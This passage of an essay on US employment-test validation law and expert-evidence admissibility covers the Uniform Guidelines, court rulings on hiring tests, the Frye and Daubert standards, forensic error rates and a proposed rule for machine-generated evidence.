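The corrected figure implies that scores would explain about 10 per cent of the variance among applicants, twice as much as before. It depends on several assumptions:

- The straight-line relationship among the 90 workers continues unchanged among lower scorers, whom the company never hired.
- Performance varies around that line by the same amount at every score.
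- The company selected people on the test itself, and not mainly on something else such as an interview.

Nobody can check the first two assumptions from the company's own records, because the rejected applicants have no ratings. The correction also adds no information about the 90 workers. Correcting both ends of the confidence interval gives a range of 0.02 to 0.56, so the company is just as unsure as before whether the relationship is more than trivial. The regulations permit such corrections, but the employer must explain them and also report the uncorrected correlation.

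The Guidelines also warn against trying many tests and relying on the few that happen to correlate with job performance. A company that tries 20 useless, independent tests has about a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one that correlates significantly with performance. A large sample reduces this danger, as does cross-validation, which means checking the result on a second group of workers.

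If a test has an adverse impact, the employer should also investigate its fairness where feasible. Under the regulations, a test may be unfair if one group scores lower but does not do correspondingly worse at work. The manufacturer would compare Black and white workers' actual performance with the performance their scores predict. If 20 of its 90 workers are Black and 70 are white, the two groups would have to differ by roughly half a standard deviation of performance, a large gap, for the difference to be statistically significant. The agencies recognised this problem and expected fairness studies mainly from large employers and test developers.

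### Testing a sample of the work

For a content validity study, the company could ask candidates to find and repair a fault in a pump. It would have to show that this exercise represents a critical part of the job, or that its exercises together cover most of the important parts. The setting and difficulty should also resemble the real work. A multiple-choice test on pump repair is less like the work maintenance workers do, so the company would have a greater need for other evidence of validity.

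A test of knowledge can also qualify if the employer defines the knowledge as a body of learned information that workers use, and must have, to do observable parts of the job. Employers must also define skills and abilities in terms of observable work. They can't use content validity to justify tests of traits such as intelligence, aptitude, personality, judgement, leadership or spatial ability, because someone has to infer those traits from behaviour. For that reason, the manufacturer probably couldn't use content validity to justify its mechanical reasoning test. It also couldn't justify a test of how to fill in its own repair log this way, because new workers would learn that on the job.

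Because it needs no correlation with performance, a content study is attractive to employers with few workers, provided that their job analysis is sound.

### Why construct validity needs the most evidence

The EEOC and the other agencies treated construct validity as the least settled of the three kinds of validity, even though it might seem the natural choice for a test of mechanical reasoning. In 1978 they described it as relatively new in employment, with little literature on how to apply it, and warned that establishing it would take an "extensive and arduous effort" involving a series of studies.

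The manufacturer would have to define mechanical reasoning precisely enough to distinguish it from, say, general intelligence or reading ability. It would also have to use a job analysis to identify the important work that mechanical reasoning is supposed to help with. It would then need empirical evidence both that the test measures mechanical reasoning and that people with more of it do that work better. The evidence for the second claim must include at least one criterion-related study that meets the standards already described.

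A small employer therefore can't use construct validity to avoid a criterion study it has too few workers to run. It can rely on a criterion study done elsewhere if that study meets the rules for such use. Extending a claim of validity to other jobs requires further research on them, unless the original study covered a group of jobs with important work in common.

This rule would have stopped Duke Power from arguing that the Wonderlic was valid for every job at the power station because it measures intelligence and intelligence helps in any job. The rule also fits poorly with Cronbach and Meehl's theory, which was about traits that no single outcome can represent. The agencies accepted the theory but still required a correlation with an outcome, probably because a supervisor's rating is much harder to dispute than the meaning of intelligence.

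### What has to be in the report

The items marked "essential" range from trivial to technical. A criterion study has 34 of them, including the name, postal address and telephone number of someone who can answer questions about the study. Some items, such as copies or summaries of unpublished fairness studies, apply only in particular circumstances. An employer may also omit an item by showing that the information is irrelevant, or that it is unavailable for reasons beyond the employer's control.

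The company must also report every comparison it made between a test and a measure of performance, including those that showed no relationship. Without that rule, a company that tried 20 useless tests could report only the one that seemed to predict performance, and readers would not know about the other 19. A company that uses a cut-off score must also explain how it chose the score and how it determined what level of proficiency is normal in the workforce.

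The Office of Legal Counsel wrote that an employer must meet between 19 and 34 essential requirements. That range is too low for construct validity. One of the 25 items in a construct validity report is the underlying criterion-related study, which the employer must normally document to the criterion standard, with up to 34 essential items of its own. Some items overlap, but a full report could still be considerably longer than the count implies. Employers with 100 or fewer workers need only record each year the selection procedures they used and the numbers of applicants, hires, promotions and terminations by sex and, where appropriate, by race and national origin. If they have reason to suspect an adverse impact, they should also keep any evidence of validity they have.

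### Rules that apply to every study

Section 9 prohibits employers from assuming that a test is valid because of its name, reputation, author or publisher. Sales literature, testimonials and figures on how many companies use the test don't count as evidence either. The manufacturer couldn't defend its test by saying that the publisher calls it a test of mechanical reasoning. Professional supervision of hiring is welcome, but it doesn't replace documented evidence. The Office of Legal Counsel takes the opposite starting position and presumes that aptitude tests are job related.

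Section 7B, however, lets an employer borrow a criterion-related study from another employer or the test's publisher if it meets three conditions. First, the study must clearly show that the test is valid. Second, job analyses must show that workers at both workplaces perform substantially the same major tasks. A study of maintenance workers at a paper mill might transfer to another paper mill, but perhaps not to a hospital where maintenance staff mostly paint walls. Third, the study must investigate fairness for each group that makes up a significant part of the borrower's labour market. If the study lacks a fairness investigation and the borrower cannot feasibly conduct one, the borrower may use the study for the time being. But it cannot rely on the study at all if other differences between the two workplaces are likely to affect validity significantly.

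Section 3B makes the search for alternatives part of the validation study. The employer should look for other tests, and other ways of using the same test, that would serve its purpose about as well with less adverse impact. The regulations therefore place more of this work on the employer than the statute does. This is practical because the employer knows which tests it considered and what they would cost. Once it has made a reasonable search and validated its test, it may keep using the test until a review is due. But if someone shows it a procedure with less adverse impact and substantial evidence of validity for the same job in similar circumstances, it should investigate that procedure.

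The evidence a company needs also depends on how it uses the scores. A correlation of 0.22 might justify turning away the lowest scorers but be too weak to justify hiring someone who scored 91 over someone who scored 90. If ranking applicants has a greater adverse impact than using a pass mark, the company needs enough evidence to support ranking. A pass mark should normally reflect acceptable proficiency in the workforce. Duke Power's pass marks had no evident connection with the proficiency of its workers.

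In *Griggs*, the Supreme Court left open whether an employer may test people for the job above the one they want. The regulations allow this if most of those who stay will probably reach the higher job within a reasonable time, seldom more than five years, unless the skills tested are ones they would mainly acquire through training or experience on the job.

Under section 5J, an employer can use a test before its validation is complete if it already has substantial evidence of validity and, where feasible, a study in progress to supply the rest within a reasonable time. The employer must record when the study began and when it should end. If the study fails to demonstrate validity, the employer can't use the test's interim status as a defence.

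Validation studies go out of date, but section 5K sets no fixed expiry date. The employer has to consider what kind of study it was and whether the job or the labour market has changed since. If the manufacturer replaced its mechanical presses with computer-controlled ones, a ten-year-old correlation between mechanical reasoning and ratings might no longer hold.

### The case that the science is out of date

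In the 1970s most personnel psychologists believed that a test's validity depended on local circumstances, because the same test correlated with job performance at one plant but not at another. In *Development of a General Solution to the Problem of Validity Generalization* (1977), Frank Schmidt and John Hunter argued that small samples and other statistical artefacts caused most of this variation.

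If the true correlation were 0.22 at every plant in the country and each plant studied 90 workers, sampling error alone would give the local results a standard deviation of about 0.10. Roughly a third of plants would find a correlation below 0.12 or above 0.32, and about 45 per cent would find no statistically significant correlation. Managers who compared results would conclude that the test worked at some plants and not at others, although it worked equally well at all of them.

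Validity generalization is a method for avoiding this mistake. Researchers pool many local studies, average the correlations, and calculate how much the results should vary because of sampling error and differences in score ranges and rating reliability. If little other variation remains, they apply the average to new workplaces without a new study. Schmidt and Hunter used such pooled results in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (1998) to estimate an average correlation of 0.51 between general mental ability and job performance, after correcting for narrow score ranges and unreliable ratings. On that view, a company hiring mechanics would learn more from the published research than from a study of its own 90 workers.

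McDaniel, Kepes and Banks made this a central complaint in *The Uniform Guidelines Are a Detriment to the Field of Personnel Selection* (2011), calling the regulations "inaccurate and inconsistent with professional practice". The statistical part of the complaint is strong. A study that can't distinguish a correlation of 0.01 from one of 0.41 is poor evidence by itself, whatever its result, and it's hard to see why an employer should have to prefer it to hundreds of others. The regulations leave some room for newer methods. Under them, agencies will evaluate new strategies as the profession accepts them, and employers may use other professionally acceptable techniques. But an employer that relied on a pooled average would still have trouble with the borrowing rule, which requires evidence that its job and the jobs studied involve the same major tasks.

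Tonowski (2015), in *The Uniform Guidelines and Personnel Selection*, replied that the problem lay mainly with the psychological profession, which would have to resolve it. He argued that rewriting the regulations would not necessarily help and would create new complications. His point looks stronger now, because psychologists have since begun to disagree about the pooled estimates themselves.

In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, Sackett, Zhang, Berry and colleagues (2022) argued that earlier researchers had often corrected too much for restricted range. Many validation studies are concurrent, meaning that the employer tests current employees, whom it hired by some other method. Earlier researchers had given these studies the large corrections that are appropriate when employers hire on the test itself. If a company hires the better half of its applicants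 on the test, the ratio of spreads, *u*, is about 1.7. If it hires the better half on an interview that correlates 0.5 with the test, *u* is only about 1.1. In the worked example, a ratio of 1.1 would raise the correlation from 0.22 to only 0.24, instead of 0.32. Sackett and colleagues recommended leaving concurrent studies uncorrected unless there was good evidence about the range, and the estimate for general mental ability fell from 0.51 to 0.31. Structured interviews, in which every candidate gets the same job-related questions, had the highest estimate, at 0.42.

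Oh, Le and Roth (2023) objected in the *Journal of Applied Psychology* that range restriction can also be substantial in concurrent studies, so leaving it uncorrected would understate validity. Sackett and colleagues defended their recommendation in a reply. The amount of restriction depends on how selective the employer was and how closely its old method resembled the test, and many published studies report neither. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (Sackett, Demeke and colleagues, 2024) pooled 113 validation studies from this century, covering 40,740 people. The average correlation was 0.16 before corrections and 0.22 after.

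The lower figures make it riskier to rely on a published average alone. They aren't a reason to return to the belief that every workplace needs its own study, because small samples still produce misleading local results. An employer that cited 0.51 in 2021 would now face an opponent citing 0.22, and much of the gap comes from disagreements over corrections and the age of the data. The rule that a report must include the uncorrected correlation at least lets a judge see how much of the claimed validity was inferred by the employer's statistician rather than observed.

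## How courts have judged validation studies and passing scores

Albemarle Paper, unlike Duke Power, went to trial with a validation study. The company used the Wonderlic and the Beta, a test of nonverbal intelligence, to screen applicants for skilled jobs at its mill in Roanoke Rapids. Four months before the trial, it hired an industrial psychologist, who spent half a day at the plant and designed a study for plant officials to carry out without him. In each of ten job groups, two supervisors who did not know the test scores ranked the workers, and the psychologist compared the rankings with the scores. The trial judge accepted the study as proof that the tests were job related, but the U.S. Supreme Court found four faults in it.

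### The faults in Albemarle's study

Beta scores correlated significantly with the rankings in only three of the ten groups. The Wonderlic came in two forms that were supposed to be interchangeable, but among six workers in the wood yard, scores on one form had a correlation of −0.25 with the rankings and scores on the other had a correlation of 1.00. The company had not analysed what skills each job needed, so it could not argue that evidence of a test's validity for one job also applied to another.

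The rankings were vague because the company told supervisors to decide which workers "did a better job", regardless of the jobs they were doing. One supervisor might have rewarded speed and another care, so nobody could tell what the test scores had correlated with.

The workers in the study were also unlike the applicants. Most held jobs near the top of their line of promotion, while applicants started lower. All the workers had experience and only four of the 105 were Black, whereas the applicants were younger, mostly inexperienced and in many cases nonwhite. Some white workers in senior jobs could not pass the tests, which the company had never required them to take.

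The objections to the rankings and the sample hold up well. Schmidt and Hunter's later work on small samples makes the objection to patchy results look weaker, since some of the groups had only six or eight workers. Sixteen of the study's 30 correlations were significant, when chance would produce one or two. A psychologist today would probably pool the groups, though pooling would not show what criteria the supervisors used to rank the workers.

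### Ranking 36,797 police applicants

An employer can also misuse a reasonably good test. New York City gave its exam for new police officers to 36,797 people on 30 June 1979. City staff had listed 42 tasks that officers perform, collected ratings of them from 2,600 officers, and commissioned 100 multiple-choice questions on five abilities, such as recalling facts and filling out forms. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York and two neighbouring states, described this process in *Guardians Ass'n v. Civil Service Com'n* (1980). Its rulings bind only the federal trial courts in those three states.

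Thirty questions were meant to test skill in human relations. The city printed rules for handling each situation above the questions, so anyone who could apply a written rule could answer them, even without that skill. The judges still thought the exam covered enough of the job that it might have been valid, but they struck down the way the city used the scores.

The city ranked candidates by score and took as many as it needed, which put the pass mark at 94. The court accepted that high scorers might well make better officers than low scorers, but not that someone who scored 98 would do better than someone who scored 97. It held that if a ranking has an adverse impact, the employer has to show that such small differences in score probably reflect differences in job performance.

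The exam was too easy, and more than 2,000 people got each score from 92 to 97. The court estimated the standard error of measurement for someone who answers *t* of *n* questions correctly:

SE = √(*t*(*n* − *t*)/*n*) = √(94 × 6/100) ≈ 2.4 points

On that basis, about 41.5 per cent of the people who scored 93 would have averaged a pass if they had taken many equivalent exams, and the same share of those who scored 94 would have averaged a fail. The estimate is rough because it treats one score as the centre of a person's likely range. By this estimate, the city wrongly passed or failed at least 1,721 of the 4,148 people with those two scores. If scores had been spread evenly, the number would have been about 300.

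The opinion's footnotes, in Syfert's *Guardians Ass'n v. Civil Serv. Comm'n*, also list the scores by race. Of the candidates who passed, 2,130 were Black or Hispanic. Lowering the pass mark to 92 would have added 1,008 more Black or Hispanic candidates and about 3,000 others, so a difference smaller than one standard error had a large effect on who could join the police.

The court suggested that the city use harder questions, or twice as many, and try out the exam beforehand. The city could also draw lots among those who passed, which it conceded it would have to do anyway when 2,000 people tied on the same score and it needed only some of them.

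The court wanted an independent basis for the pass mark. This could be a study of job performance, a professional estimate of the ability the job requires or, at the very least, a natural break in the distribution of scores. Setting the mark at a natural break reduces mistakes because few people score near it, but the break does not show what the job requires.

### How measurement error affects people near the pass mark

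Suppose a test has a standard error of 3 points and a passing score of 70. A candidate whose true score (her average over many equivalent tests) is 72 fails if chance lowers her score by more than 2 points, or 0.67 standard errors. If the errors follow a normal curve, this happens about one time in four. A candidate whose true score is 68 passes about one time in four.

The table gives the chance of failing for candidates with different true scores. The last column uses the average of four tests, which halves the standard error.

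| True score | Pass mark 70 | Pass mark 67 | Pass mark 70, average of four tests |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 66 | 91% | 63% | over 99% |
| 68 | 75% | 37% | 91% |
| 70 | 50% | 16% | 50% |
| 72 | 25% | 5% | 9% |
| 76 | 2% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |

If the job requires a true score of 70, lowering the pass mark to 67 makes the candidate with a true score of 72 less likely to fail, but the candidate at 68 now passes 63 per cent of the time instead of 25. Averaging four tests makes both errors less likely. Neither change shows that 70 is the right requirement.

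### A timed run for transit police

The Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority (SEPTA), which runs Philadelphia's transit system, required applicants for its police force to run 1.5 miles in 12 minutes. In 1993 and 1996, 55.6 per cent of men and 6.7 per cent of women passed. The Third Circuit's *Lanning v. Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority* (1999) describes how SEPTA arrived at the 12-minute limit. Paul Davis, an exercise physiologist, rode the trains with officers for about 20 hours and consulted 20 experienced officers, who thought an officer should be able to run a mile in full gear in 11.78 minutes. Davis rejected that standard because he thought anyone could meet it. He first chose an aerobic capacity of 50 mL/kg/min, but because that would have excluded so many women, he lowered it to 42.5, which corresponds to the 12-minute run.

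SEPTA's statisticians found that fitter officers made more arrests and won more commendations. One testified that this finding could justify any cut-off, since more fitness always meant better performance. The court replied that "more is better" can't justify a particular cut-off, because an employer could then set it high enough to exclude almost every woman. It held that a cut-off with a discriminatory effect must measure the minimum qualifications necessary for successful performance of the job. Davis's expertise alone did not prove that 42.5 was that minimum. *Third Circuit's Lanning v. SEPTA Decision* (Sharf, 1999) quotes a statement that Davis's earlier study, for a Florida sheriff's department, had found no correlation between the run and successful police work.

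SEPTA had also mistakenly hired a woman who failed the run. It later commended her, nominated her repeatedly for Officer of the Year and made her one of its two defensive tactics instructors. One successful officer doesn't disprove a correlation, but many serving officers also failed the fitness test, and SEPTA had never checked whether they did the job worse.

Other circuits ask for less. In *Spurlock v. United Airlines* (1972), a case about hiring pilots, the Tenth Circuit gave employers a lighter burden when public safety is at stake. Judge Weis, dissenting in *Lanning*, argued for the same approach, but the majority refused because the 1991 Act endorsed only the Supreme Court's earlier concepts of business necessity. The Eleventh Circuit upheld a practice in 1993 because it was demonstrably necessary to an important business goal. Under *Guardians*, an employer that can justify ranking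 candidates by score may set the cut-off wherever its vacancies run out. That is close to the "more is better" argument that failed in *Lanning*, although the *Guardians* court demanded strong evidence for it.

When the case went back to the trial judge, he upheld the run again, and two of three Third Circuit judges agreed in *Lanning v. Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority* (2002). They relied on a study of 12 job standards. People who passed the run met the standards 70 to 90 per cent of the time, while people who failed it did so 5 to 20 per cent of the time. The majority accepted that "minimum qualifications" meant "likely to be able to do the job". The women who sued had argued, in effect, that a cut-off was too high if some of the people below it could do the work. The majority was right to reject that reading, because it would make almost every cut-off unlawful.

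But the study compared everyone who passed with everyone who failed. Those who passed would include people who finished in 9 minutes, and those who failed would include people who needed 16. If fitness matters to the work, a cutoff of 11 or 13 minutes would also produce a large difference between the groups. To defend a cutoff of exactly 12 minutes, SEPTA needed evidence about people who finished in slightly less or slightly more time than that.

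Judge Theodore McKee, dissenting, pointed out that SEPTA did not require officers to meet the standard when they first went on duty, which could be two and a half years after they applied. Serving officers regularly fell short of it with no demonstrable harm to public safety. The majority answered that SEPTA did test serving officers, and that only a successful union challenge had stopped it from disciplining those who failed. It added that nearly all the women who trained for the run could pass after moderate training. Their success makes the rule less harsh, but it isn't evidence that the job requires a 12-minute run.

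### A study that compared one test with another

Chicago hired paramedics without a physical test until 2000. Over the next nine years, about 800 men and 300 women took its new strength test, and 98 per cent of the men and 60 per cent of the women passed. Five women who failed in 2004 were licensed paramedics who had moved patients safely in other jobs. The Seventh Circuit decided their case, *Stacy Ernst v. City of Chicago*, in 2016.

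The city's consultant had given serving paramedics strength tests and work samples, exercises meant to imitate the job. Those who did well on the strength tests tended to do well on the work samples. This supports the strength tests only if the work samples resemble the job, since a strong person may do well on two tests of strength whether or not the job requires it. According to the Illinois State Bar Association (ISBA), the city proved neither that the entrance test reflected important parts of a paramedic's performance nor that the skills it tested were connected to the job. Justia's *Ernst v. City of Chicago* (2016) adds that the court found the test significantly harder than the work.

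The paramedics in the study were volunteers and unusually strong. The men averaged 282 pounds in a leg lift, compared with 245 pounds for men in a study of several hundred other paramedics. To compensate, the consultant added results from New York City paramedics when setting the pass mark, but did not use them to check whether the test was valid. The trial judge accepted all of this, but the appeals court reversed. Workforce, a trade magazine, quotes the appeals court's reason, which was that a difference in scores "must correlate with a difference in job performance".

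### An exam that was "minimally valid"

Boston promoted police officers to sergeant in strict order of exam score. In 2005 it promoted 9 of 224 Black and Hispanic candidates (4 per cent) and 57 of 401 others (14 per cent). In 2008 it promoted 1 of 213 Black and Hispanic candidates and 25 of 291 others. The exam was based on a 1991 study of sergeants' work and a less thorough update by consultants in 2000. A written test counted for 80 per cent of the score, and a rating of education and experience counted for the rest.

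In the First Circuit's *Lopez v. City of Lawrence* (2016), the city's own expert, James Outtz, testified that the written test alone did not cover a representative sample of the job. He thought that adding the rating of education and experience made the whole exam "minimally valid", though candidates differed so little on the rating that it accounted for only about 5 to 7 per cent of the final score. Outtz had some credibility as a critic of such exams because he had co-written a Supreme Court brief attacking New Haven's exam in *Ricci*. The trial judge believed him, and the appeals court affirmed.

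In *Lopez v. City of Lawrence*, the First Circuit asked whether a test materially improves an employer's chances of choosing people who will perform better than those it rejects. It treated the Uniform Guidelines as persuasive at most. A few months later, the Seventh Circuit measured Chicago's study against the Guidelines' technical standards. The dissenting judge in *Lopez* objected that Boston had not shown that the old job studies were still applicable and reliable, or that the exam sampled the critical skills, and argued that either flaw should have been enough to defeat Boston's defense of the exam. The result in *Lopez* is also hard to reconcile with *Guardians*, which required much more than minimal validity before an employer could rank candidates by small differences in score.

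### When the test is a laboratory test

Boston's police department has tested its officers' hair for drugs every year since 1999. Black officers who tested positive argued that hair can pick up cocaine from a person's surroundings, and that Black officers' hair was more likely to do so. Roughly 99 per cent of Black officers passed, as did almost all white officers, so the pass rates would have satisfied the four-fifths rule. The First Circuit nevertheless held in *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014) that the officers had shown a disparate impact, because the difference in pass rates was statistically significant. The court did not require them to prove that the difference was large enough to matter in practice.

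Mealey's (2017) reported that when the case returned in December 2016, the court held that the test was job related, but that the officers might still win by proving that the department had refused a less harmful alternative. The alternative was to follow a positive hair test with a series of random urine tests. If the hair test wrongly reported that 10 officers used cocaine, and the urine tests cleared nine of them, only one would lose a job by mistake. But urine tests detect only recent use, so they might also clear a user who stopped in time.

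An officer or applicant who proposes an alternative has to show that it would work. In *Erdman v. City of Madison* (2024), a woman who failed a firefighters' physical test proposed another test already used elsewhere. SHRM reports that she lost because she had no testimony that that test would produce candidates who were roughly as qualified.

### How far judges should trust the experts

The studies that failed at Albemarle and Chicago had no sound measure of the job. SEPTA had success rates on job standards, and Boston had a survey of what sergeants do. But the quality of the evidence does not explain every result. Boston won with a job analysis that was up to 17 years old, while New York lost with a recent one that drew on 2,600 officers.

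Appeals courts treat validity mainly as a question of fact, so they overturn a trial judge's finding only for clear error. In 2015 another federal judge in Boston ruled that the city's 2008 exam for promotion to lieutenant was not sufficiently job related (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Smith v. City of Boston*). He was still working out a remedy when the First Circuit upheld the sergeants' exam (Maatman and Califano, 2017). Two judges therefore reached opposite conclusions about whether similar exams from the same city were lawful.

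Judges have been good at spotting faults that need no statistics, such as a vague instruction to supervisors or a sample of unusually strong volunteers, but less reliable with numbers. In *Albemarle*, the Supreme Court gave the study too little credit because it took scattered results from tiny groups as a sign that the jobs really differed. In the second *Lanning* appeal, the court trusted the experts too much. It had earlier worried that one of SEPTA's correlations might be weak, but then declared it high enough to be statistically significant, although statistical significance does not show that a relationship is strong.

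Courts probably defer too much on pass marks in particular. An expert can testify from data that fitter officers make more arrests, but how many failures a police force should tolerate is a policy judgement. The Third Circuit recognised this in 1999, when it set the legal standard itself. But three years later it accepted a definition of "minimum" that came from SEPTA's side and that the trial judge had never stated.

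## How judges decide whether scientific evidence is reliable enough to admit

In the hiring cases, a judge usually heard the psychologists and then decided how much weight to give their studies. When a jury will decide the case, the judge must first decide whether the jurors may hear the expert. US courts have used two main tests for this, one from 1923 and one from 1993. Judges consider how often the expert's method gives the wrong answer only under the 1993 test.

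### From general acceptance to reliability

James Frye, on trial for murder in Washington, D.C., wanted an expert to tell the jury that he had passed an early lie detector test, which tracked changes in blood pressure. The trial judge did not allow the testimony, and the appeals court agreed in *Frye v. United States* (1923). It held that a scientific technique must have "gained general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs", and found that physiologists and psychologists had not yet accepted this one.

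Under the *Frye* test, judges don't have to assess the science themselves, but the result depends on whom they count as the relevant field. Physiologists had no stake in the blood pressure test. But people who doubt a method seldom make a career of it, so if the field for fingerprint comparison consists of fingerprint examiners, general acceptance is almost guaranteed.

The Federal Rules of Evidence took effect in 1975, and Rule 702, on expert witnesses, did not mention general acceptance. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), two children with serious birth defects and their parents sued the maker of Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. The company's expert had reviewed more than 30 published studies and found no link. The families' eight experts relied on animal studies, chemical comparisons and unpublished reanalyses of other people's data, which the lower courts rejected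 under *Frye*. The Supreme Court held that Rule 702 had replaced *Frye*, and told federal judges to assess reliability for themselves. It suggested five considerations:

- whether anyone can test the theory or technique, and has done so
- whether it has been through peer review and publication
- its known or potential rate of error
- whether there are standards that control how people use it
- whether the relevant scientists generally accept it

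The Court said these were not a checklist. The new test also turned out to be no easier to pass. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, excluded the families' experts again when the case returned to it.

*General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997) dealt with experts who cite real studies but draw conclusions the studies don't support. Robert Joiner, an electrician and former smoker, blamed his lung cancer on PCBs, chemicals in the transformers he repaired. His experts cited a study in which infant mice developed a different cancer after being injected with massive doses of PCBs. The Court found "too great an analytical gap" between such data and the experts' opinion. It also held that appeals courts should overturn a trial judge's ruling on an expert only for abuse of discretion, so two judges can reach opposite conclusions about the same method and both rulings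 can stand.

In *Kumho Tire Co. v. Carmichael* (1999), the Court extended the judge's duty to check reliability to all expert testimony, including testimony based on experience. The expert in that case had inspected a burst tyre by eye and hand and blamed a manufacturing defect. The Court said that judges may use whichever *Daubert* factors suit the subject, and should expect experts to be as rigorous in court as their field expects them to be outside it. Because this standard depends on the field's own practice, it is demanding for an engineer but weak for an expert whose field has never measured its accuracy.

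These decisions bind only the federal courts. Most states now use *Daubert* or something close to it, while others, including New York and Illinois, still use versions of *Frye*. A forensic examiner in Manhattan could therefore face different standards for admitting evidence in state and federal court. Florida's legislature adopted *Daubert* in 2013, and the state's supreme court rejected the change in 2018 but adopted it in 2019.

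### The 2023 amendment to Rule 702

Even after *Daubert*, many federal judges let jurors decide some questions about whether expert testimony was reliable. If a party objected that an expert had too little data, the judge might say that this affected the weight of the testimony, not its admissibility. This practice led to the latest change to Rule 702, according to the *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) by Jesse Furman, a federal trial judge who chairs the committee that drafts the rules.

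Since 1 December 2023, the rule has explicitly required the side offering an expert to show that it is more likely than not that the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and "reflects a reliable application" of them to the case. The Supreme Court had required this standard of proof for preliminary questions since 1987, but the rule's text had never mentioned it. The last requirement used to be that the expert had applied the method reliably, and the new wording focuses on the opinion itself. For example, an examiner might compare two fingerprints competently but then overstate the result by swearing that nobody else could have left the print.

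Appeals courts have begun to enforce the amended rule. In *EcoFactor v. Google* (2025), an expert told jurors that three companies had agreed to pay a particular royalty rate for EcoFactor's thermostat patents. The Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, found that the licences did not support this testimony and ordered a new trial on damages. In *Engilis v. Monsanto* (2025), the Ninth Circuit upheld the exclusion of an expert who blamed the weedkiller Roundup for a man's cancer without reliably ruling out obesity as the cause. It also said that Rule 702 contains no presumption in favour of admission.

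Two opinions can't show how often trial judges now exclude experts they would once have admitted. In both cases, a company was challenging a civil plaintiff's expert, and such challenges already tended to succeed. Furman's committee evidently thinks the confusion extends beyond experts. In May 2026 it voted unanimously to seek public comment on writing the more-likely-than-not standard into Rule 104(a), which governs preliminary questions about evidence in general.

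### Why criminal courts admitted methods with no error rate

Of the five *Daubert* factors, the "known or potential" error rate comes closest to requiring validation. Journals can publish papers on a method without anyone measuring its accuracy, a laboratory can follow strict standards and still get wrong answers, and a profession can accept a mistake. To measure an error rate, someone has to test the method on samples whose source is known and count the errors, much as an employer validates a hiring test by comparing scores with job performance. But the word "potential" weakens the requirement, because a judge may take it to mean that someone could measure the rate later.

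*Up to the Courts* (Skene, 2018) retells a story from Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in Manhattan. In 2008 Rakoff asked a firearms examiner for the error rate of his method, and the examiner said it was zero. Asked how that could be, the examiner replied that "in every case I've testified, the guy's been convicted". The convictions were not independent evidence of his accuracy, because his testimony had helped produce them.

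Skene contrasts such examiners with a car mechanic, who replaces a fuel pump, turns the key and finds out at once if the diagnosis was wrong. A court might reasonably trust the mechanic's experience because it includes that feedback. A fingerprint examiner rarely learns who left a print, and so may become more confident over twenty years of casework without becoming more accurate.

Judges who noticed the problem found it hard to act on. In January 2002 Louis Pollak, a federal judge in Philadelphia, ruled in *United States v. Llera Plaza* that fingerprint examiners could describe similarities between prints but could not tell jurors that two prints matched. Two months later he reversed himself, partly because he had seen no evidence that the FBI's certified examiners made an unacceptable number of errors. But hardly anyone had looked for such evidence, and Rule 702 requires the side offering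 an expert to show that the testimony is reliable. In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a print from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, and held him for two weeks before Spanish police traced the print to someone else.

Congress had by then begun to worry about crime laboratories and commissioned a study from the National Academy of Sciences. The Academy's report, *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States* (2009), concluded that only nuclear DNA analysis had been rigorously shown to link evidence to a specific person or source consistently and with a high degree of certainty. DNA analysis grew out of academic biology, where researchers expect to measure error, while police laboratories developed most other methods to help solve crimes. The Academy also doubted that judges could fix the problem, because they rule on one case at a time and usually lack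 scientific training, and appeals courts review their rulings deferentially.

Research on court decisions supports that pessimism. Peter Neufeld, a co-founder of the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, reviewed federal appeals in *The (Near) Irrelevance of Daubert to Criminal Justice* (2005). In the first seven years after *Daubert*, the government won all but six of the 67 reported decisions on defence challenges to prosecution experts, and only one conviction was overturned. Defendants whose own experts were excluded lost 44 of 54 appeals. Michael Risinger, a law professor, found in *Navigating Expert Reliability* (2000) that civil defendants won most of their challenges to plaintiffs' experts, while criminal defendants almost always lost their challenges to the government's.

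Appeals are a skewed sample, because if a judge excludes the prosecution's expert and the jury acquits, there is no appeal to count. Civil plaintiffs also tend to offer new theories about what caused an illness, whereas prosecutors offer methods that courts have accepted for decades, so the two groups might have had different success rates even if judges were perfectly consistent. But the Academy said long use could not substitute for testing. Money probably matters too, because a drug company can hire scientists to attack an expert's data and most criminal defendants can't.

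Many judges have since looked for a compromise. Skene describes courts that let examiners point out similarities but barred them from saying how likely different sources were to produce those similarities. Critics object that jurors then can't judge how much the similarities prove. If two cartridge cases share a dozen scratches, jurors need to know how often cartridge cases from different guns share that many. After the Academy's report, the Obama administration set up a national commission on forensic science, and in 2016 the administration's science advisers proposed measuring examiners' error rates directly. Attorney General Jeff Sessions let the commission expire in 2017.

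### A proposed rule for machine-generated evidence

Rule 702 applies to witnesses. If an expert relies on an AI system to reach an opinion, the judge can examine that reliance. But a police officer who doesn't know how facial recognition works might run the software and read the result to the jury. The officer gives no expert opinion, so Rule 702 does not clearly apply. The rules on authenticity do apply, but they require only enough evidence for a reasonable juror to find that the system produces accurate results.

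Proposed Rule 707 was meant to close this gap. The text in Furman's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2025) covered machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert and that would fall under Rule 702 if a witness gave it. A court could admit such evidence only if it met Rule 702's requirements. The rule exempted "simple scientific instruments", such as thermometers and scales. Proskauer, a law firm, reports that the committee voted eight to one in May 2025 to publish the proposal, with the Justice Department dissenting.

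The comment period ran from 15 August 2025 to 16 February 2026. Of the 59 written comments submitted by the deadline, Furman counted 3 supporting the rule as written, 27 supporting it with changes and 27 opposing it. The witnesses at a January hearing were also sceptical, according to Bloomberg Law's *Draft Courts Rule on AI-Created Evidence Draws Lawyers' Scrutiny* (2026).

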